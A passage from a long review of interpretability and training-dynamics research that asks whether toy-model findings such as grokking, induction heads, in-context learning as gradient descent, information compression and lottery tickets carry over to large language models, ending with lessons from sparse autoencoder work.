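| With synthetic facts | 96% | 93% | 7% |

The contrast between the two tasks matches the one that Wang and colleagues found, but the evidence for a delay is much weaker. Abramov and colleagues describe a clear late jump on the comparison task, but according to the caption to the training curves, familiar and unfamiliar questions behaved similarly. A second plot is more helpful. When they reach 100% accuracy, the models with and without synthetic facts perform about equally on unfamiliar questions, and after that only the model with synthetic facts keeps improving. This is late generalization, but they do not report how many steps it took. On the composition task there was no late jump, and with full Wikipedia paragraphs the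 gains on unfamiliar questions were modest.

The experiment also can't show that the ratio was responsible. The enlarged comparison set had 50 times as many facts as the original, and the team, unlike Wang and colleagues, did not vary the ratio and the amount of data separately. A threshold of 3.6 also may not carry over from one task to another. In Wang and colleagues' invented world, that ratio would cover about a fifth of all possible two-step conclusions, but 8,000 questions cover less than 2% of the possible pairs of 1,000 places.

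### Long plateaus in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several attempts at a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to Qwen3-4B, an open model with about 4 billion parameters. The model had to use an invented language to write programs that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. Before training, it solved none of these problems in 128 attempts.

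The model learned nothing when rewarded only for complete solutions, because every attempt failed and earned no reward. The team therefore first rewarded the share of test cases each program passed, then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 more steps, the model solved fewer than 1% of the problems. Then its success rate rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

Sun and colleagues call this grokking, but it lacks the gap between training and test performance. The training set had 742 problems and each step used 48, so the model went through the set almost 30 times during the plateau. It was still failing on the training problems, so it had not memorized anything that a general rule could later replace.

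Sampling attempts is enough to produce such a curve. Each step included 768 attempts, so at a success rate of 0.1%, fewer than one per step succeeds on average, while at 1% about eight do. Every success makes others more likely, so progress is very slow at first and then accelerates. When the team stored successful attempts and fed them back into training, the jump came earlier. On a harder set of puzzles, even partial credit never led to a complete solution.

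*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) explains these plateaus mathematically for a simplified one-layer transformer that has to carry out a chain of steps and is rewarded only for the final result. If the training problems include many chain lengths, each slightly longer than the last, success on shorter chains makes the next length learnable and the reward rises smoothly. If the lengths are far apart, the reward stalls and then jumps. Experiments on multiplying numbers of different lengths showed a similar pattern. The remedy is therefore to add problems of intermediate difficulty, whereas toy grokking speeds up with more examples of the same kind or stronger weight decay. Huang and colleagues nevertheless call the jumps "grokking-type".

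*Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) uses the same label for a plateau in models that learn biographies. During this plateau, a model has learned the sentence templates but has barely begun to learn which facts belong to which person. The loss stagnates, so this too is slow learning of the training data.

*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) does report a gap, as models trained on a single mathematics problem kept improving on test problems after they had mastered the training problem. The paper calls this "post-saturation generalization" and compares it to grokking. The resemblance is limited, since the main experiments on its causes used Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had already learned a great deal of mathematics in pretraining. The model also writes new solutions at every step,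 so the text it learns from keeps changing even though the problem stays the same. The gains came mainly from the reward-driven part of the training loss, with some help from a term that encourages varied answers, and neither resembles weight decay slowly removing memorized answers.

### When developers run short of text

According to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025), web text grows by about 3% each year, while the computing power spent on pretraining grows fourfold. Developers will therefore train for more passes over the same text, and a large model trained this way can memorize it. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) concludes that this makes grokking relevant to language modelling, since further training might turn memorization into understanding without new data. It illustrates this with the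 training curve of the modular-addition network.

Training data are already repeated on a modest scale. For OLMo 3, repetition was capped at four to seven passes for some kinds of text, and the Phi-4 Technical Report describes gains from up to twelve passes over synthetic data. The last step in the argument, that memorization leads to a late recovery, is the doubtful one.

Recent experiments with deliberately scarce text found overfitting without the later recovery that would indicate grokking. Kim and colleagues trained models of 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 200 million tokens. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, the loss on held-out text fell over the first several passes through the data and then rose. The best weight decay was between 0.8 and 3.2, about the strength used in the modular-addition network, and the best runs lasted only 8 to 16 passes. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026)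 confirmed the benefit of strong weight decay in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, where it lowered the held-out loss of a 257-million-parameter model trained on 100 million tokens from 3.88 to 3.42.

Weight decay here limits overfitting from the start rather than correcting it later. Tuning weight decay well may therefore remove the delay in generalization along with the overfitting, as happened in the tiny networks of Pearce and colleagues.

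Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, extended the useful number of passes much further, partly by using smaller batches and partly by cutting the text into new sequences on each pass. With a billion tokens, the held-out loss was lowest after 32 passes for a model of 1.5 billion parameters and after 240 for one of 153 million. Min reports no second fall in the loss after overfitting set in. But researchers in these studies are looking for the best stopping point, so they have little reason to train far beyond it. If text behaved like the invented facts of Wang and colleagues, a second fall might take more than a thousand passes.

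Training for that long would be impractical at the scale of frontier models. Min estimates that a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens of text would approach its best loss after about 214 passes through the data, which would take more than 22 years on about 6,000 GPUs. The estimate extrapolates far beyond the experiments, and Min presents it only as an illustration.

Repetition may also fail to produce memorization when the corpus is large. Zuo, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Train Smarter, Not Longer*, measured how long a 100-million-parameter model retained an advantage on text it had trained on. Most of the advantage disappeared within 1 to 5 billion tokens of further training. When passages were repeated 4 billion tokens apart, the held-out loss fell as fast as it did with fresh text. A model that forgets each passage before seeing it again is in much the same position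 as a model in single-pass pretraining. Zuo and colleagues expect larger models to forget more slowly, but they tested only one size.

#### A second rise in accuracy

The same study contains the most suggestive result so far. Zuo and colleagues trained their model repeatedly on 0.8 billion tokens of mathematics mixed with varying amounts of web text, and tested it on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Accuracy rose, peaked and then fell. The peak came after about 30 passes with only a little web text and after 125 to 175 with more. Accuracy later rose again in some configurations, including the one that peaked earliest.

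The researchers compare this second rise to grokking and leave it for future work. It occurred in a language model, on natural-language mathematics, after performance had begun to decline. But the researchers do not report whether the model had fitted its training data by then, or whether the held-out loss also recovered. With 500 problems, a difference of two or three percentage points could be due to chance.

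#### What would count as grokking

*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that grokking often looks less striking when researchers plot loss instead of accuracy, so loss is the safer measure. A convincing case of grokking in a pretraining run with repeated text would meet four conditions.

1. The loss on the repeated text has become low and steady, and is well below the loss on unseen text from the same source.
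2. The loss on the unseen text stalls or rises for much longer than the model took to fit its training text, and then falls below its earlier best value.
3. The fall occurs in several runs and does not coincide with a change in the data or the learning rate. Many training schedules end by lowering the learning rate, which can reduce the loss quickly on its own.
4. Researchers can identify a computation that grew during the delay, and disabling it removes the late improvement.

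The plateaus in reinforcement learning fail the first of these conditions, and it is still unclear whether the second rise on MATH500 meets them all. The average loss could also hide grokking in a single skill, since a corpus teaches thousands of them. To test for this, researchers could mix the invented facts of Wang and colleagues into a training corpus that is repeated many times, and hold back some of the two-step conclusions. They would then have a test set for one skill, a known circuit to look for, and a ratio they could vary to see whether the delay changes as it did in the toy model.

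## Four other findings that began in small models

Grokking depends on conditions that large training runs seldom meet. Other effects first seen in small networks seem to depend less on such conditions, and researchers have had longer to look for them in large models. There has been substantial work on four of them: attention heads that copy, in-context learning by gradient descent, a late phase in which networks discard information about their inputs, and sparse subnetworks that can learn on their own.

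### Induction heads

An attention head computes a query, a key and a value vector at every token. It compares the query at the current token with the keys at earlier tokens, and the better a key matches, the more of that token's value the head passes on. In a one-layer model, the key at a token depends only on that token. A head can therefore use the second "Mrs" in a story to find the first "Mrs", but not the word that came after it.

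Elhage and colleagues worked out how two layers solve this problem. A head in the first layer copies information about each token into the position after it. A head in the second layer, called the induction head, builds its keys from this information, so the key at "Dursley" represents "Mrs", the word before. When "Mrs" appears again, the query at "Mrs" matches the key at "Dursley", and the induction head raises the score of "Dursley" as the next word. Elhage and colleagues traced both steps in the weights of a small model without MLPs, then tested the heads on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Knowing which words usually follow which doesn't help predict such a sequence, but the heads still attended to the right tokens.

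#### The search in larger models

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training, the largest with 13 billion parameters. They wanted to know whether induction heads account for most in-context learning, the ability to use earlier parts of a text to predict later parts without any change to the weights. They measured this ability by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a passage than at the 50th, which later researchers call the token-loss difference. In models with more than one layer, the difference rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and induction heads formed in the same period. This was well before the late surge in copying that Lv and colleagues reported. A difference of 0.4 means that the probability the model assigns to the correct token is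 typically about 1.5 times as high at the 500th position as at the 50th.

The models' predictions changed as you would expect if they had learned to copy. On the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, they became better at completing "The Dursleys", which appears several times. They became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

In small models, the team could also test cause and effect. It changed the design so that each key included part of the preceding token's key, which lets one layer do what normally takes two. One-layer models then showed the jump they otherwise lacked, and deeper models showed it earlier. When the team removed the induction heads from small models without MLPs, almost all of the token-loss difference disappeared.

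Olsson and colleagues did not remove heads from their full-scale models. In the 13-billion-parameter model, they found heads that copied random sequences and also either matched words across English, French and German or recognized patterns such as a month followed by an animal. These examples make it plausible that induction heads have a wider role, but don't show how much they contribute. The team called its evidence causal for small models and mainly correlational for large ones. It also offered a rival explanation, that the jump happens when heads in different layers start to work together in many ways. Induction would be only one of these ways, and larger models have room for more of the others.

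#### Which heads matter for few-shot learning

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested 12 open models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They measured few-shot learning, in which a model sees worked examples of a task (here ten) and then answers a new question of the same type. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs carry a compact representation of the task. To identify function-vector heads, they averaged each head's output over normal prompts for a task and inserted the average into prompts with shuffled answers. A head scored highly if this made the right answer more probable. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) had already found that some influential function-vector heads in GPT-J do not act as induction heads on repeated random tokens.

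In seven of the 12 models, the top 2% of induction heads and the top 2% of function-vector heads did not overlap. But the two kinds of behaviour are correlated, and in most models the function-vector heads scored higher on induction than about 90 to 95% of all heads. Removing the strongest induction heads may therefore also remove some of the function-vector mechanism.

Yin and Steinhardt separated the effects of induction heads and function-vector heads by removing each group while keeping the top heads of the other. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still reduced it considerably. The two groups had similar effects in the 70-million-parameter model, and the gap widened as models grew. Studying only the smallest model would therefore have led researchers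 to overestimate the role of induction heads in the larger ones.

The choice of measure explains much of the disagreement with Olsson and colleagues. When measured by the token-loss difference, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the smaller models, though the gap shrank with size. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern in three newly trained models. Removing function-vector heads harmed few-shot accuracy more than removing induction heads did, while the reverse was true for the token-loss difference.

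#### Training models that have little reason to copy

Induction heads could still be important during training even if they contribute little to few-shot learning in the finished model. In the Pythia models, Yin and Steinhardt saw induction heads emerge at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had started out as induction heads, but none changed the other way. Yin and Steinhardt suggested that learning induction might help models develop the more complex function-vector mechanism.

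Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested the link with a training method called Hapax. When a pair of tokens appeared a second time in a passage, Hapax left the second token of the pair out of the loss, so the model gained nothing from learning to copy it. This excluded 31.7% of the 41.7 billion tokens used to train a model with a billion parameters. After 5,000 steps, an ordinary model continued repeated random sequences with 93.7% accuracy, while the Hapax model managed 13.3%. A model with the same number of tokens excluded at random reached 93.5%, so the drop was not caused by having fewer tokens in the loss.

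The team then gave the fully trained models 34 few-shot tasks that require a new answer, such as naming the capital of Egypt after seeing the capitals of Greece and China.

| Few-shot test | Ordinary model | Hapax model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard examples | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| Examples that never contain the right answer | 15.1% | 22.1% |

The second row is the fairer comparison, because some tasks repeat the same answer and a model can succeed by copying it from an example. Both models acquired the ability at about the same time, function-vector heads still formed in the Hapax model, and a comparison at 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends. This kind of few-shot learning therefore doesn't require widespread copying. The experiment can't rule out a smaller role for copying, since one head in the Hapax model still reached a high induction score, compared with 12 in the ordinary model.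 Accuracy was low in both models, and harder forms of few-shot learning may develop differently.

Şahin and colleagues also recalculated the token-loss difference using only tokens that a model could not predict by copying. The ordinary model showed no sudden jump on these tokens. The abrupt change that Olsson and colleagues saw therefore seems to be mainly the model learning to copy, which is what the toy circuit does.

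#### Copying in current models

Induction heads are still a normal part of language models. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) reports 13 to 15 of them in ordinary 1.7-billion-parameter models, but only four in models of the same size with a built-in copying component. Together with the Hapax results, this suggests that induction heads form because training rewards copying and no other component already does it.

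Large models can often copy without their strongest induction heads. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that several models lost between 3.6% and 63.7% of their improvement on repeated random text when their top five induction heads were removed, with GPT-2-large losing the least. Removing every induction head is more damaging. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), doing so reduced models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on an artificial sequence task and severely impaired a 3-billion-parameter model. A test that removes only a few heads can therefore make the mechanism look less important than it is.

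Theorists are also still studying induction heads in toy models. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, proved that a simplified transformer's weights stay within a 19-dimensional subspace during training. In their experiments, only three of those dimensions accounted for the emergence of an induction head. The time the head took to emerge grew with the square of the context length, and other researchers could look for the same relationship in language models.

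### In-context learning as gradient descent

Function vectors describe how a model represents a task, but they don't explain how it works out the task from examples. One proposal is that, as the model processes the prompt, it trains a small temporary model that exists only in its internal states. The original model's weights stay fixed. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues showed in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022) how attention could do this with gradient descent, the basic training method that adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the loss.

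#### One attention layer as one training step

Suppose a prompt contains N pairs of inputs and outputs, (xᵢ, yᵢ), followed by a new input x. The temporary model is y = Wx, and its loss on the examples is

L(W) = (1/2N) Σ ‖Wxᵢ − yᵢ‖².

One step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes W by

ΔW = −(η/N) Σ (Wxᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢᵀ.

If W starts at zero, the prediction for the new input after this step is

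ΔW x = (η/N) Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x).

Linear attention is a simplified form of attention without the softmax, which normally converts the matches between queries and keys into shares that add up to 1. For a query q, keys kᵢ and values vᵢ, its output is

Σ vᵢ (kᵢ · q).

The two expressions are identical if each key is xᵢ, each value is yᵢ, the query is x, and the output weights multiply the result by η/N. One layer can therefore carry out one training step, and a stack of layers can carry out several.

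For example, if the pairs are (1, 2) and (2, 4) and the new input is 3, the sum is 2 × 1 × 3 + 4 × 2 × 3 = 30, and dividing by two gives 15. With a learning rate of 0.4, the prediction is 6, which is correct for y = 2x. But if both pairs are (1, 2), the same layer predicts only 2.4. A single step with a fixed learning rate cannot fit every prompt, so the layer can at best learn a rate that works well on average.

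Von Oswald and colleagues trained linear-attention layers on randomly generated regression problems, with ten examples per problem and new problems at every training step. The trained layer's predictions almost exactly matched those of one step of gradient descent, even on inputs outside the training range. When the team blended the trained weights with the weights they had constructed by hand, the loss did not change. This is strong evidence that training found the constructed solution, apart from trivial differences in scale. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) offers an explanation by proving that a single linear-attention layer can do no better than one such step.

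Deeper networks learned to beat plain gradient descent by also correcting for the curvature of the loss, and adding MLPs let them handle nonlinear problems. Von Oswald and colleagues suspected that language models learn from prompts in similar ways, and they interpreted induction heads as a special case. But they expected their results for linear attention to explain only a limited part of this complex process.

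#### Tests on pretrained models

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, distinguished the claim that some set of transformer weights can carry out gradient descent on a given task from the stronger claim that ordinary pretraining produces such weights. The regression experiments support only the weaker claim, because researchers trained those networks on sequences of worked examples from the same family of problems they used for testing. A language model learns from ordinary text, in which such sequences are rare.

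Shen and colleagues also compared the constructed weights with those of real models. For a model as wide as LLaMA-7B, the construction would require more than 99.99% of the entries in the query and key matrices to be zero, but the real matrices contain far fewer values near zero. This mismatch is weaker evidence against the construction than it seems, because von Oswald and colleagues pointed out that only certain products of the matrices have to match. A model could store the same inputs and outputs along different directions, and its matrices would then perform the same computation with few zeros.

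Another objection concerns the factor η/N, which depends on the number of examples. Shen and colleagues asked how a model would learn to set it, and noted that it becomes infinite when there are no examples. Ordinary attention partly avoids this problem because its softmax makes the attention weights add up to 1, which has a similar effect to dividing by the number of examples. But with the softmax, the layer no longer performs exactly the calculation in the proof.

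Shen and colleagues' best argument is that language models often answer differently when the examples in a prompt are reordered, whereas gradient descent on a batch averages over all the examples, so their order makes no difference. They confirmed the order effect in LLaMA-7B by putting eight examples from a news-classification task in ten different orders. Equivalent procedures must be equally sensitive to order, so the result rules out ordinary full-batch gradient descent as an exact description of how the model learns from a prompt. A model could still do something similar that gives some examples more weight than others.

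Shen and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the examples instead of placing them in the prompt. The two methods changed the model's output probabilities differently, and how they compared depended on the dataset and the number of examples. This challenges an earlier claim by Dai and colleagues (2023) that in-context learning in language models amounts to implicit fine-tuning. It is weaker evidence against the toy mechanism, because the temporary model in that mechanism need not correspond to the whole language model or to any part that a researcher would think to fine-tune. Shen and colleagues therefore call the equivalence an open hypothesis.

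More recent work has extended the theory without settling whether it applies to language models. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proposes that transformers with ordinary softmax attention may learn to classify examples through a related method, kernel gradient descent. *Learning without training* (2025) observes that research on this idea in standard transformers has mostly used prompts made of input-output pairs, a narrow sample of what people ask language models to do. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (May 2026) calls the idea that each layer performs one step a "still-debated hypothesis". To confirm it, researchers would have to find the temporary model inside a language model, alter it, and show that the answers change as the theory predicts, which the work on LLaMA-7B did not attempt.

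### The compression phase

The claim about compression is much broader because it concerns how any deep network learns. It comes from the information-bottleneck theory, which holds that a good internal representation keeps what is relevant to the answer and discards everything else about the input. The theory describes this balance using mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If X is the input, Y the correct answer and T the state of a layer, I(X; T) measures how much the layer reveals about the input, and I(T; Y) measures how much it reveals about the answer.

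*Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, 2017) measured how much information each layer held about the input and about the answer during training. According to *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), the networks had up to seven layers and solved a simple two-way classification task. In a short fitting phase, the layers gained information about the answer. In a longer compression phase, which began once the training error was small, they gradually lost information about the input. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the compression to the randomness of training on small batches. They argued that once there is little error left to correct, the weights drift at random, which wipes out irrelevant detail.

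The finding attracted attention because, as *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory* (2021) explains, the training procedure does not explicitly reward compression, yet the theory credited compression for deep networks' ability to generalize. The timing of compression also resembles that of grokking, and *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics* (2025) compares the two.

#### How the activation function affects the measurement

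In *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2018), Andrew Saxe and colleagues argued that the compression phase depended on the activation function, the rule that turns a neuron's input into its output. They tested several activation functions and ways of measuring information. The compression phase appeared with functions that level off at both ends, such as tanh, whose output stays between −1 and 1. They usually saw no compression phase with ReLU, which is more common in practice and has no upper limit.

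This is partly because of how researchers estimate mutual information. In a network without added noise, different inputs normally produce at least slightly different internal states, so the exact state would identify the input and there would be nothing to measure. Researchers therefore sort the states into bins and measure how much the bin reveals about the input. Suppose a neuron multiplies its input by a weight, then applies its activation function, and the bins are 0.1 wide.

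| Input | Tanh, weight 1 | Tanh, weight 10 | ReLU, weight 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.96 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 8 |

With a weight of 1, tanh puts the four inputs in four different bins, which gives 2 bits of information if all four are equally likely. With a weight of 10, they all fall into the top bin, and the estimated information drops to zero. ReLU still puts them in four different bins at that weight. Weights often grow during training, so a tanh network can appear to compress its inputs just because its neurons' outputs are reaching their limits.

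Saxe and colleagues also saw compression when they trained on the whole dataset at once, which removes the randomness that was supposed to cause it. Their results showed that a separate compression phase is not universal, but did not rule out compression itself, as *Information Bottleneck and its Applications in Deep Learning* (2019) points out. Later measurements were also mixed. *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression* (2023) reports no clear large-scale compression phase in an image classifier, but several smaller phases that varied from layer to layer. The first shift from fitting to compression came as the loss began to fall faster, whereas the original theory places it after most of the error has gone.

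#### A similar pattern in language models

The two phases have since reappeared in much larger networks. In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) studied checkpoints of OLMo 2, a family of open language models. In the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models, the internal states first gained information about the text that followed. When the loss began to level off, they slowly lost information about the preceding text, and this second phase took up most of pretraining. The 1-billion-parameter model went through the first phase but did not compress in the same way.

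OLMo 2 does not use tanh in its MLPs, so the original objection doesn't apply directly, but the result still depends on an indirect measurement. Conklin and colleagues reduced each internal state to a direction, compared it with a set of random directions, and calculated how evenly the states were spread among them. If states bunch together, the estimate falls even if they remain distinguishable to later layers. The team says its estimates are useful for comparing models on the same text but don't measure the true amount of information. It also had to approximate the context with strings of up to four tokens, because longer strings recur too rarely.

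The pattern also differs from the original. When the team considered only single tokens, information about the input fell while information about the output held steady, as Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had described. With longer strings, both fell. Conklin and colleagues suggest both fell because input and output are much the same in language modelling, where each word is first something to predict and then part of the context.

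Across 47 open models, those with a higher ratio of information about the output to information about the input tended to do better on benchmarks, with a correlation of 0.52. This doesn't show that compression causes good performance, and Conklin and colleagues themselves cite earlier work by Goldfeld and colleagues (2019) in which networks generalized without compressing. The original explanation is also hard to apply to language models, because it requires the training error to be close to zero, which a language model never reaches in single-pass pretraining.

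### Lottery tickets

The lottery ticket hypothesis also concerns what a network can do without, in this case weights instead of information. Engineers had long known that they could prune (delete) most of a trained network's weights with little loss of accuracy, but the small networks that remained were usually hard to train from scratch. Frankle and Carbin (2018) found in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* that how well these small networks train depends on their starting weights. Their procedure has four steps.

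1. Give a network random starting weights and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network, then delete the weights that have ended up smallest.
3. Reset the remaining weights to their saved starting values.
4. Train this smaller network alone, and repeat the process to delete more.

Frankle and Carbin found subnetworks in small image classifiers that had less than a fifth of the original weights but matched the full network's accuracy in a similar number of training steps. Some learned faster and generalized better. The same subnetworks did worse when given new random starting weights. Frankle and Carbin called the successful subnetworks winning tickets because a large network contains so many possible subnetworks that at least one is likely to start with a lucky combination of weights. They hoped that others could use these tickets to train networks with less computation, design better networks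 and perhaps transfer a ticket from one task to another.

#### A later starting point for larger networks

The procedure did not work as described on larger image networks. In *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues changed the third step, resetting the remaining weights to their values from between 0.1% and 7% of the way through training instead of their random starting values. With this change, they found subnetworks of ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, that matched the full network's accuracy on the large ImageNet collection with about a fifth of its weights.

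The same researchers gave a reason in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2020). They made two copies of a network at some point in training and continued training each copy on the same examples in a different order. Then they tested networks whose weights lay between those of the two finished copies. If these networks also performed well, the outcome no longer depended on the order of the examples. Subnetworks reached full accuracy only if they passed this test. Those trained on simple handwritten digits passed it from the start, while those trained on ImageNet passed it only after a short period of training.

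This changes the hypothesis as well as the procedure. The random starting weights of the small networks already contain a winning ticket, but in the larger networks, training has to change the weights slightly before one exists.

Researchers have also looked for tickets in language models, and *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2024) cites work on pretrained ones. In the best-known example, Chen, Frankle and colleagues (2020) removed 40 to 90% of the weights, depending on the task, from BERT, a language model with about 110 million parameters, and could fine-tune the remaining subnetworks as successfully as the full model. These tickets start from fully pretrained weights, so they are even further from the original claim about random weights.

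Using tickets to make training cheaper has proved harder, because the procedure finds a ticket only after training the full network. If each round deletes a fifth of the remaining weights, getting down to 11% of the original weights takes ten rounds of training. Even one extra round would be extremely expensive for a frontier model.

### How the four cases compare

Induction heads appear twice in the table because the copying mechanism fared better than the larger claim about in-context learning.

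| Toy finding | Result in larger models | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads copy repeated sequences | Carried over | Ordinary text contains a great deal of repetition, so training rewards the same circuit in models of every size tested |
| Induction heads account for most in-context learning | Carried over in altered form | They explain much of the improvement on repeated text, but Yin and Steinhardt found that few-shot learning in larger models depends mainly on function-vector heads |
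| Networks fit their data, then compress their inputs | Carried over in altered form | The original result depended on the activation function. Conklin and colleagues found two phases in models of 7 and 32 billion parameters, but with a different measure and no confirmed cause |
| Sparse subnetworks can train alone from their random starting weights | Carried over in altered form | Larger networks are too sensitive to the order of the training examples at the start, so the subnetworks need weights from slightly later in training |
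| Attention learns from a prompt by gradient descent | Not found | The toy networks trained only on regression problems, and Shen and colleagues found that a pretrained language model responds to the order of examples in a way that ordinary gradient descent does not |

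## What the record implies for research effort

Of the best-known findings from toy models, only the copying circuit of induction heads has appeared more or less intact in large models. This would justify abandoning toy models for frontier models only if these findings are typical of toy research, work on frontier models goes better, and a toy finding is worth little without a counterpart at scale.

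### How often toy findings fail to carry over

Nobody knows how often effects found in toy networks fail to carry over to large models, and the rate cannot be estimated from the famous cases. For six of them (the addition circuit, grokking, induction heads, in-context learning by gradient descent, the compression phase and lottery tickets), the share that carried over depends on what counts as a match. Only induction heads match fully, which gives one in six, or 17%. Including partial matches adds the addition circuit, the compression phase and lottery tickets, which raises the share to 67%. It rises to 83% if the delays reported in pretraining also count as a form of grokking.

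Six cases would leave the rate very uncertain even if they were a random sample. At the 95% confidence level, one success in six is compatible with a true rate anywhere between 0.4% and 64%.

*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, a position paper by Alan Jeffares and Mihaela van der Schaar, argues that three popular effects rarely appear in practice: grokking, lottery tickets and double descent, in which the test error falls, rises and then falls again as a network gets larger. By June 2025 the papers that introduced these effects had 7,272 citations in total, and 149 papers at the 2024 NeurIPS conference mentioned at least one of the effects by name. But the three are far from a random sample. Jeffares and van der Schaar chose them from what they call edge cases, effects that challenge researchers' intuitions "without appearing prominently in practical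 deep learning applications", so an effect that had turned out to be common in practice would not have qualified. The examples support the paper's advice on how to study such effects, but they can't be used to estimate how often toy findings fail.

Selection can also work the other way. Induction heads are probably famous largely because researchers kept finding them in larger models. A toy result that nobody looked for at scale appears in no tally. Even grokking has had only three pretraining studies, and less famous findings have presumably had less attention. The true rate at which toy effects appear in large models could therefore be higher or lower than the famous cases suggest.

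A single rate would be of limited help in choosing a project anyway. Trott observes that the field lacks clear principles for deciding when a finding in one model generalizes to another, and expects progress to come from linking the design of models to the mechanisms they develop. The well-known cases already allow a rough version of this. Copying, for example, carried over to large models because it helps them predict ordinary text. A researcher who knows which conditions produced an effect can check whether a large model's training meets them before searching for the effect there.

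### Sparse autoencoders and the missing test

Researchers can also work on large models for a long time without learning much. The DeepMind team's own example is the sparse autoencoder, which is trained to reconstruct a model's internal state accurately as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one concept. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) recounts how researchers demonstrated the method on small transformers and then scaled it up to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet.

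The team spent much of 2024 working on sparse autoencoders to find out whether they could make any internal state readable. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the team learned little about this in the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's 2023 paper on the method. The team did establish that the method did not fail at frontier scale, and it found designs that reconstructed the internal state more accurately with the same number of active directions. But some error always remained, and the team could not tell how much was acceptable or what reducing it would make possible.

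The team learned far more once it tried sparse autoencoders on tasks. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the team tested whether the autoencoders helped to detect harmful requests, including requests disguised with tricks that were not in the detector's training data. They expected that a detector built on a few readable directions would not rely on accidental clues and so would work better on new tricks. They compared it with a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the model's whole internal state, fitted to labelled examples.

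The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new tricks. A detector using one direction from the autoencoder couldn't fit its training examples. A detector using about 20 directions could fit them, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar requests. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. The autoencoder did help the team notice that its harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets.

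Smith and colleagues would not have changed direction over this result alone, but other groups had reported similar failures. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could match autoencoders even at spotting accidental clues in a dataset. A related post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, reports that promising results for autoencoders repeatedly disappeared once the researchers worked hard on a simpler alternative. The DeepMind team moved most of its effort elsewhere, though it still considers autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for. Anthropic also still uses them, and its *Circuits Updates* (2026) describe them as a valuable tool.

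The team had worked on realistic models throughout, but it lacked a test that the method could fail, and that problem is separate from model size. Research on toy models can include such tests. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026), from the Alignment Research Center, describes a collection of tiny networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. To show that they understand a network, researchers must estimate its accuracy by reasoning from its weights, without running it on examples. They then compare the error of this estimate with the error from sampling inputs using the same amount of computation. A stricter test measures how surprising the network's accuracy remains once someone has the explanation. The largest network that the center believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. The center has put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 parameters, which finds the second-largest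 of ten numbers, but has not succeeded.

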